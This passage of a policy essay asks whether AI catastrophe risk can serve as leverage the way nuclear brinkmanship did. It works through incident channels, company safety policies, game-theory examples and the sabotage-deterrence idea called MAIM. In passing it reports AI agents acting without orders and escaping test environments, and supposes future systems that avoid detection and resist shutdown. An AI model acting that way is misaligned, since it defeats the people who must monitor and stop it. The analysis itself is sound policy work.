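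A full government takeover is also conceivable. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that the following year the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". If the government ran the leading American project, the president could both stop the danger and accept a concession for stopping it. Companies could no longer undercut him by pausing on their own.

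The accord moved in the other direction by leaving safety to the companies. A state that cannot direct its own developers can promise other states little about what those developers will do. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) make the related argument that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

Government ownership would also do little about systems that act without orders. Officials would probably depend on the same researchers and monitoring tools that missed the warning signs at OpenAI. Secrecy might make things worse, since Hugging Face, an outsider, first announced the July attack.

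Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that nuclear command was much looser than the popular image of a president with his finger on the button. Leaders got concessions in 1962 and 1973 without full control over their own forces, so imperfect control over AI doesn't necessarily rule out leverage. OpenAI did stop its agents once it noticed them. On this evidence, developers of current systems have more trouble detecting a danger than ending it, and better monitoring could help them detect it.

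An attack on one company's servers is unlikely to frighten a government into a major concession. An AI system that could do so would have to be more capable, and would probably also be better at avoiding detection and resisting shutdown. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories already cannot guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve this. Nuclear weapons did not become harder to control as they became more powerful, because a more destructive warhead was no more likely to launch itself.

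## Can a threat be sent and understood among many developers?

A developer that could start and stop a danger at will would still have to make its rival understand that the danger was a threat. In 1973, Soviet leaders saw American forces go on alert, knew which government was responsible, and had heard from Kissinger what it wanted. An AI developer, by contrast, would raise the danger by doing more of its everyday work while several competitors did the same.

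### What a risky move tells a rival

A nuclear alert costs money, tires crews and makes accidents more likely, and it gains the government no territory or new weapons. Its only benefit comes from how the rival responds, so a rival that notices an alert can infer that the other side wants something and will run a risk to get it. The rival may still fail to work out what the other side wants, as Soviet leaders did in 1969.

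Racing benefits a company even if no rival reacts, because shorter tests get its product to customers sooner. Kluth writes that Trump believes the United States is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing cannot ease off without losing as long as it is slightly behind. A rival therefore learns little about either government's resolve from seeing it race.

Two different developers could behave the same way. Suppose an unworried developer would gain 5 from winning and lose 95 in a disaster, and thinks the risk is 2%. A determined developer would gain 15 and lose 85, and thinks the risk is 10%. The highest risks they would accept are 5% and 15%, so both keep racing. Now suppose A adds four percentage points of danger and both believe it. The unworried developer faces 6% and gives way, but the determined one faces 14% and keeps racing. If A mistakes the determined developer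 for the unworried one, it adds danger without making its rival give way.

The mistake matters even if A has no interest in brinkmanship. Alarming test results might change the unworried developer's mind. The determined developer already accepts that the danger is serious, so A would have to offer it something, such as a pause on both sides.

Nuclear powers made ambiguous moves too. A new missile might be meant to frighten an enemy or to be useful in a war. But governments could also put their forces on alert, which had little use except to send a message. AI developers have few equivalents. Even switching off safety monitoring would free computing power for research, so rivals might not recognize it as a threat.

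A developer could remove some of the ambiguity by stating a demand. Its rival would then ask whether the developer would stop racing after getting the concession. In the earlier two-racer model, a party gained 0.20 by continuing to race alone.

### Five developers instead of two

Suppose five developers each run a project with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, that chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The remaining developers still face about four-fifths of the original danger.

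Suppose A, one of the five developers, offers to stop if B makes a concession. A's stopping would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1.84 percentage points. B would lose 95 in a catastrophe, so this would reduce its expected loss by 0.0184 × 95 = 1.75. If B kept the prize, it would have only a 90.4% chance of enjoying it, because a catastrophe might come first. B would therefore give up a prize worth as much as 1.75 / 0.904 = 1.9. If A alone were responsible for the whole 9.6% risk, B would give up a prize worth as much as 10.1.

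A could get more by making its own project more dangerous. B's limit of 5% now applies to the risk from A's project, so B gives up its original prize of 5 once that risk passes 5%. By then the total risk has reached 12.4%. Three developers outside the dispute also bear the extra danger, so they have strong reason to side against A.

They also have a reason to leave the concession to B. Suppose A would stop if any one of its four rivals made a concession, and the rival that made it would lose 1. Each rival gains 1.75 if A stops, so each would concede if it were sure that nobody else would. But each does better if someone else concedes, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all four behave alike, each holds out 83% of the time. The chance that the other three all hold out is then 57%, so the expected gain from conceding equals the loss (0.57 ×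 1.75 ≈ 1). There is a 47% chance that nobody concedes, whereas a single rival with the same offer would always concede.

A could name B as the one who must concede. That avoids the volunteer's dilemma, but B's concession would protect three competitors that had given up nothing, and could cause B to fall behind them.

B may also face more than one threat. If all five developers raised their own risk to 6%, the total risk would be 26.6%, and satisfying A would reduce it only to 21.9%. The others might make incompatible demands, such as one wanting B to publish its models and another wanting B to keep them private. B also could not check that a concession had worked, because nobody can observe a fall of a few percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe.

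These figures assume that every project adds its own danger, but additional competitors can also make each project more dangerous. In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. When hostile teams know each other's capability, the leader can do only as much safety work as its lead over the second team allows.

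Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With *n* teams, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), so the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams, 80% with four and 83% with five. These percentages come from the model's extreme assumption about hostility and are not forecasts. Leverage depends on how much the risk changes when a team leaves. A team with no competitors would take every precaution, so in a two-team race the loser removes all the danger by dropping out. In a five-team race, one departure lowers the risk by about three percentage points on average, and doesn't lower it if the team that leaves was in third place or lower.

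### From the hotline to an AI incident channel

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained by letter and through intermediaries, and their messages could take hours to arrive. Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would remove the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to a direct teletype link between their capitals, which opened that August.

President Johnson used the hotline during the Middle East war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. He told Moscow that aircraft leaving American carriers were going to investigate, not to join the war. The hotline let him explain a move that might otherwise have looked like a threat. Leaders could also have used it to make threats, because they commanded the forces that created the danger.

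American and Chinese officials have tried to build something similar for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the effort to talks in Woodside, California, in 2023, where Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI. According to people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed this as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". Two years later, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel.

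The U.S. and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue shortly before a summit in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council referred to an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary agent that breaks into a website.

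According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

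Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The Medicare breach shows why, since governments cannot pass on a warning that a company has not yet given.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A government that received an alert would need to know which kind it faced. It might mistake a sincere warning for a disguised threat, or suspect that the other side was calling an attack an accident.

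Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

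Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how it would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither AsiaOne nor KJZZ reported that the incident channel had opened. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

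| | Washington–Moscow hotline | US–China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | The two leaders | The two governments, through staff they had not named by mid-November |
| Who can end the danger | The same two leaders | Mostly the companies |
| What prompts a message | A leader's decision during a crisis | An incident above a threshold that the governments have not published |
| Main use | Explaining intentions | Warning of something that has already gone wrong |

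The AI channel could still reduce the risk of war by stopping a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it is poorly suited to brinkmanship. A government that reports an escaped system is admitting a failure and perhaps asking for help, and if it also demanded a concession, its rival would have a reason to distrust the next alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, though he thought talking could help both governments understand the risks.

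### How the companies address one another

American AI companies have discussed slowing down largely in public. In his September essay, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination among developers on the pace of their work, and international cooperation between governments. Anthropic acted alone only on evaluators, the only step Altman promised to match.

That exchange worked as communication. Amodei named a specific step, Anthropic took it, and a competitor knew what matching it would mean. But this step was the easiest of the three to match, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing development. Altman did not promise to slow down if Anthropic did.

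The exchange contained no threat either. Amodei did not warn that Anthropic would behave more dangerously if others refused. He appealed to the whole industry at once, so every developer could approve and wait for another to act first.

Competitors may have learned something about Anthropic's resolve from the essay, though. A company that races without warning of catastrophe could be either unworried or determined, but one whose chief executive gives that warning and keeps building looks determined, if competitors believe him. They may doubt him, because talk of enormous power also attracts investors. They may also think he expects Anthropic to make AI safer than they would.

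The federal government has since given the companies another way to talk. On 3 December officials met representatives of the six companies that signed the White House accord, and they agreed on dates for carrying it out (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Regular meetings could make it easier for the companies to agree on a joint slowdown, but these dates concern each company's own controls, and the group includes no Chinese developer.

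### Policies that depend on what rivals do

A company can also announce in advance how it will react to its competitors. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the other developer had done, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

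A competitor could read the policy as a threat that OpenAI will cut its own safeguards if the competitor does. The threat is weak because OpenAI promised to keep the extra danger small, and a rival has little reason to give way to a small danger. The policy may still discourage a competitor slightly, because any advantage from cutting safeguards might not last. The policy is also a weak assurance, because even if a careful competitor never triggers the exception, one careless developer anywhere in the industry could.

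Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival close behind Anthropic can conclude that the company will probably keep going. This resembles a commitment to stand firm in a game of chicken, but Anthropic attached no demand to it, and a rival that fell further behind would gain only a chance that Anthropic would then pause.

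Policies of this kind could also result in no one pausing. If all five developers in the example adopted one and none had a significant lead, none would have to stop, even if they all believed the 9.6% figure.

Anthropic's June offer to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same is closer to a real assurance because it depends on what the others do rather than on who is ahead. It becomes harder to rely on as the number of developers grows. If each competitor is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, a developer with one competitor can be 90% confident that a joint pause will hold. With four competitors, that falls to 66% (0.9⁴), and with nine, to 39%.

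None of these policies was written mainly to influence rivals. Companies also use them to tell employees, customers and regulators what to expect, and to assure investors that the company will not fall behind through excessive caution. A competitor reading one has to guess how much of it was meant for competitors.

### If computing power leaves only two players

There may be fewer players than developers. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, few companies can afford them, and most of those companies answer to either the US or the Chinese government. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

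Much of the lost leverage returns if the contest is between two governments. Suppose three of the five developers are American and two are Chinese, and Washington can stop all three of its own. Its offer to do so would cut the danger from 9.6% to 4.0%. If B is now Beijing, with the same stakes as before, accepting would spare it an expected loss of 5.4 and require it to give up a prize worth 4.5 on average. Beijing would concede, whereas B refused to give up the same prize when only one developer offered to stop. There would also be no free riders and only one demand to satisfy.

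This is the best answer to the problem of having many developers, but it depends on Washington being able to stop three companies on command and start them again if Beijing refused. The accord that Trump signed with the companies gives him no such power, and he wants them to go faster. Beijing may have firmer control over its own companies, but it would still need to be confident that Washington could stop and restart the American ones.

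The concentration of computing power may not last. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind". The Commerce Department had tightened the rules that week, including for Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. McGuire, however, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. DeepSeek's success with limited hardware and the spread of published models make it easier for other developers to compete, at least from slightly behind the leaders.

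Racing would also remain ambiguous if the contest were reduced to two governments. Each would still have reasons to race besides frightening the other, and Trump repeated after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". Chip restrictions could make American intentions harder to read. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. A Chinese official who agreed would probably see an American threat based on the danger of AI as another attempt to hold China back, much as the Chinese delegation saw the American warnings in 2024.

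## Could AI risk still serve as leverage in some form?

An attack on a rival's data centre would be much harder to misread than racing, and the best-known proposal for deterring an AI race relies on threatening such an attack.

AI danger might influence a rival in three other ways. A state behind in AI could threaten to make the technology more dangerous for everyone unless it got a share of the benefits. A leading state or company could offer to slow down if its rivals did the same. Or a dispute over AI could lead states back to ordinary nuclear brinkmanship.

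### The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument has five steps:

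1. The first state to build superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that its rivals could not withstand. Some might defeat nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines or a complete missile defence.
2. The likeliest route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. A developer could run 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times faster than a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.
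3. Such a project endangers every other state. If its owner keeps control, it can dominate them. If its owner loses control, which Hendrycks and his co-authors expect of any full-speed recursion, everyone may die.
4. Rivals can stop the project fairly easily. They can spy on it, secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its cooling or power systems by computer, and finally bomb its data centres. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one.
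5. Each state expects its rivals to do this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rivals' projects, and that they need only recognise this, without a treaty. To keep this deterrence stable, it suggests that states tell each other how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake.

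In Schelling's theory, the party making a demand also creates the danger, whereas under MAIM that party is trying to stop a danger its rival created. Sabotage is also a deliberate act, so the threat of it depends little on chance.

The danger of an accident still makes MAIM's threat of attack somewhat easier to believe, because a government that thinks a rival's project could kill its citizens has a reason to attack even if it would suffer heavy losses. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect fear of an accident alone to restrain the racers. They worry that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

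### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique, and Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious threshold for attacking, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could also prevent the strike. Because each side would be watching the other for an ambiguous sign of danger, the three foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

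*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes another of the critics' objections, that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked. If so, it is less clear that conceding is better for a state than both sides standing firm, as leverage requires. Suppose a project costs a tenth of what success would be worth, and sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the project not worth starting.

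In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

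Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections, the state may not know when the rival has done something that calls for sabotage. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor. This would delay some of the benefits of AI.

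Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD stable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these, which are a clear red line, visible danger, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. The lack of visibility is close to the problem Arnold described in AI Frontiers. They consider it uncertain whether MAIM has the other three:

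- the victim of an attack can still retaliate
- its retaliation will succeed
- the weapons themselves are unlikely to escape control.

Their most damaging objection is that the United States could deter the sabotage. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by disabling an American data centre. Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington could refuse to give way, promise massive retaliation, protect its projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

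Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong test for MAIM, because MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on striking first, as the United States did to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur needs no arsenal that can survive an attack, and it can stay anonymous, since a state may hesitate to start a project that it expects someone to disrupt. MAIM also has the more modest goal of delaying superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

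Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines, because its purpose is to shape what a rival believes about risk. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems to want to test that limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word. If talks failed to make the limits clear, small early attacks would show a rival that it had crossed one. They argue that even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its data centres that it could otherwise spend on research.

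The point about ambiguity answers part of the criticism, since leaders in nuclear crises did not have exact thresholds either. But a blackout is a single event that everyone notices, whereas a recursion could grow out of ordinary research, and a state might cross the line without realising it was close. The comparison with Iran is weaker because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer American attacks, while the United States and China both do. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM works differently from MAD, then MAIM is poor evidence that AI risk can serve as leverage the way nuclear risk did.

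### A threat from the state that is behind

A state that expected to lose the AI race could threaten to skip safety work on its own systems, or to publish a powerful model, unless the leader gave it a share of the benefits. This comes closest to the threat made by Schelling's climber, who moves down a slope while roped to a rival, because the state would be raising the risk of catastrophe for both itself and the leader.

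The payoffs from the earlier two-racer model give a sense of how much it could obtain. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −15. Suppose the state that is behind has a 10% chance of overtaking the leader, and there is a 5% risk of catastrophe, which would rise to 7% if it skipped its safety work. What happens then depends on whether skipping the work also helps it to win:

| | Effect on the leader | Effect on the state that is behind |
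|---|---|---|
| Its chance of overtaking stays at 10% | Loses 0.32 | Loses 0.28 |
| Its chance of overtaking rises to 30% | Loses 0.69 | Gains 0.09 |

If skipping the safety work would not help the state win, the leader should suspect a bluff, because skipping it would hurt the state almost as much as the leader. If skipping it would raise the state's chances of winning to 30%, the threat is believable, and both sides would prefer a deal in which the leader hands over something worth between 0.09 and 0.69. This is the best case for AI danger as leverage. But more than half of the leader's loss comes from its lower chance of winning rather than the added risk of catastrophe, so the leader would mostly be rewarding a competitor for racing less hard.

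The threat would be empty if the state was so far behind that its systems could not cause a catastrophe. The state would also need a share that the leader could not take back. Delaney, who wrote the critique of MAIM with Wildeford, doubts that any earlier promise could bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. The state would therefore want its share early, as chips or access to models, but these would help it catch up, which the leader wants to prevent.

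A threat to publish a model would rely on the harm that third parties could do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on infrastructure, where operators sometimes leave flaws unrepaired for decades. An engineered disease could spread back to the state that published the model, but a poor country that relied little on computer networks would have less to fear from hackers. It might therefore be able to accept a greater risk than a rich country, as North Korea can in Fearon's auction.

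But publishing a model would be a single irreversible act, and the state's own model would normally be weaker than the leader's. A stolen model would be more dangerous, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American one if it wanted to. A state that stole the leader's model would have caught up, so it would have less need to ask for a share.

MAIM's defenders and the critics discussed above cite no government that has made either threat. Chinese companies publish powerful models, but Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect open models to bring lasting advantages in global influence. The companies would have that reason to publish their models no matter what the United States conceded.

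### An offer to slow down together

A leader could instead offer to slow down for as long as its rivals did, and to resume if they cheated. Anthropic made an offer roughly like this in June 2026.

In the two-racer model, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% whether one party races or both do, and a catastrophe lowers each party's payoff by 15. Each party then gets 0 if both pause and −0.75 if both race, while a party that races in secret as the other pauses gets 0.20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither party would pause without a guarantee. Now suppose each pauses on condition that the other does, and the race resumes if either catches the other cheating. Each party then does better by pausing than by cheating if the chance of detection is above 21%.

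If the loss from a catastrophe were only 5, the chance of detection would have to be above 74%. A greater shared danger therefore makes an agreement possible with weaker inspections. The danger works as leverage in that a rival accepts a limit it would otherwise refuse, though the leader has to accept the same limit.

The calculation assumes that a cheater gains no lead before its rival catches it. If recursive self-improvement could turn a few secret months into a decisive advantage, inspectors would have to be far more reliable.

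Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for a related reason. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would expect the other to continue in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could help enforce an agreement and give states a reason to accept inspections.

Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so neither side would face sudden defeat. He recommends better intelligence about rival programmes, continued investment in AI, and protection of society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience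 and want to avoid disrupting American progress in AI. These plans could make war less likely, but they do not include a slowdown in AI development by either country. Greater resilience would also reduce any leverage a rival could gain by threatening sabotage.

### A return to nuclear brinkmanship

The upper end of MAIM's escalation ladder leads back to the danger of nuclear war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it, and estimates how likely each is:

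- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that the threat of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a delay of that length, so his figures imply a 42% chance of one. The 17-point difference is the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome that would carry the greatest danger of nuclear war.

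Delaney expects the United States to yield because its public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because a settlement that left both countries powerful would satisfy most American aims. He says it might still refuse, because its leaders may fear that conceding would look weak, or may think China is bluffing, since China has issued "final warnings" before without acting on them.

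The attacks he lists range from hacking to assassinations, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would disable electronics across the country. An attacker who escalated through these steps would raise the chance of a war that neither side wanted, as Kennedy did in 1962.

Powell's formula for resolve, (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), shows why China might be willing to run a greater risk than the United States. Suppose a nuclear war would cost each side 100 (*d*). China would gain 10 by prevailing (*w*) and lose 60 by submitting (*s*), because it fears domination. The United States would gain 20 by prevailing and lose only 5 by submitting. The highest risk of war China would accept is then about 64%, compared with about 21% for the United States, so the United States should give way first.

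The American limit depends on what China does with its own projects. If Washington thought China would race ahead after forcing the United States to stop, the United States might also lose 60 by submitting. Its limit would rise to about 67%, and China's advantage would disappear. Delaney makes the same point without the formula. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI development, which would make the United States more willing to settle.

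In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives reasons to doubt that China would lose so much by submitting. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could avoid missile defences.

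Fearon concludes that advanced AI would give its owner only limited power to coerce another nuclear state, which could still use the risk of nuclear war as leverage. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

If his argument holds, nuclear weapons would protect a state that had lost the AI race from the leader's demands. A state would therefore have less to fear from losing, and less reason to sabotage its rival or risk nuclear war over AI. Delaney gives the survival of nuclear deterrence as one reason he doubts that China will expect to lose its power.

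But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming attack could lead to war even if the attack was technically impossible. He also suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first and then copy it, in which case it would have no reason to attack. He thinks both countries could carry out some limited or ambiguous attacks with little chance of a nuclear response, so a single act of hacking would probably not start a nuclear crisis.

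Fearon leaves loss of control out of his argument and says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. A nuclear arsenal could deter an American government that controlled its superintelligence, but it might not deter a superintelligence that nobody controlled. If China feared an uncontrolled superintelligence, it could still have a strong reason to attack.

### Which conditions each route meets

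| Condition | Threat of sabotage | Threat from the state that is behind | Offer to slow down together | Nuclear brinkmanship over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding beats mutual firmness | Doubtful, unless the attacker threatens more than the project | Yes, if the state adds enough danger | Yes, if both sides believe in the danger | Yes, unless submitting looks as bad as war |
| Visible risk | Open attacks are visible, but the project that provokes them may not be | Hardly, if the state skips safety work | Hardly, but inspectors could check compliance | Yes, once attacks are open |
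| Rises in steps | Yes, from spying to bombing | Possibly for skipped safety work, but not for publishing a model | Not needed | Yes, though some steps are very large |
| Falls after a concession | Yes, if the attacker keeps its word | Yes for future work, but not after publication | Partly, because existing models remain | Mostly |
| Partly controlled | The attacker chooses whether to strike | Yes for skipped safety work, but publishing is a deliberate act | Not needed | Yes |
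| Legible demand | Partly, because the red line is vague | Yes, if the state says what it wants | Yes | Partly, for the same reason as sabotage |

Nuclear brinkmanship over AI meets the conditions about as well as the crises of 1962 and 1973 did, except that the rival might not know exactly which AI work to stop. Of the four, only the state that is behind would bargain by making an AI catastrophe more likely. Its weakest point is visibility, because the leader could not easily tell whether the state that is behind had skipped its safety work, or had resumed that work after getting a share.
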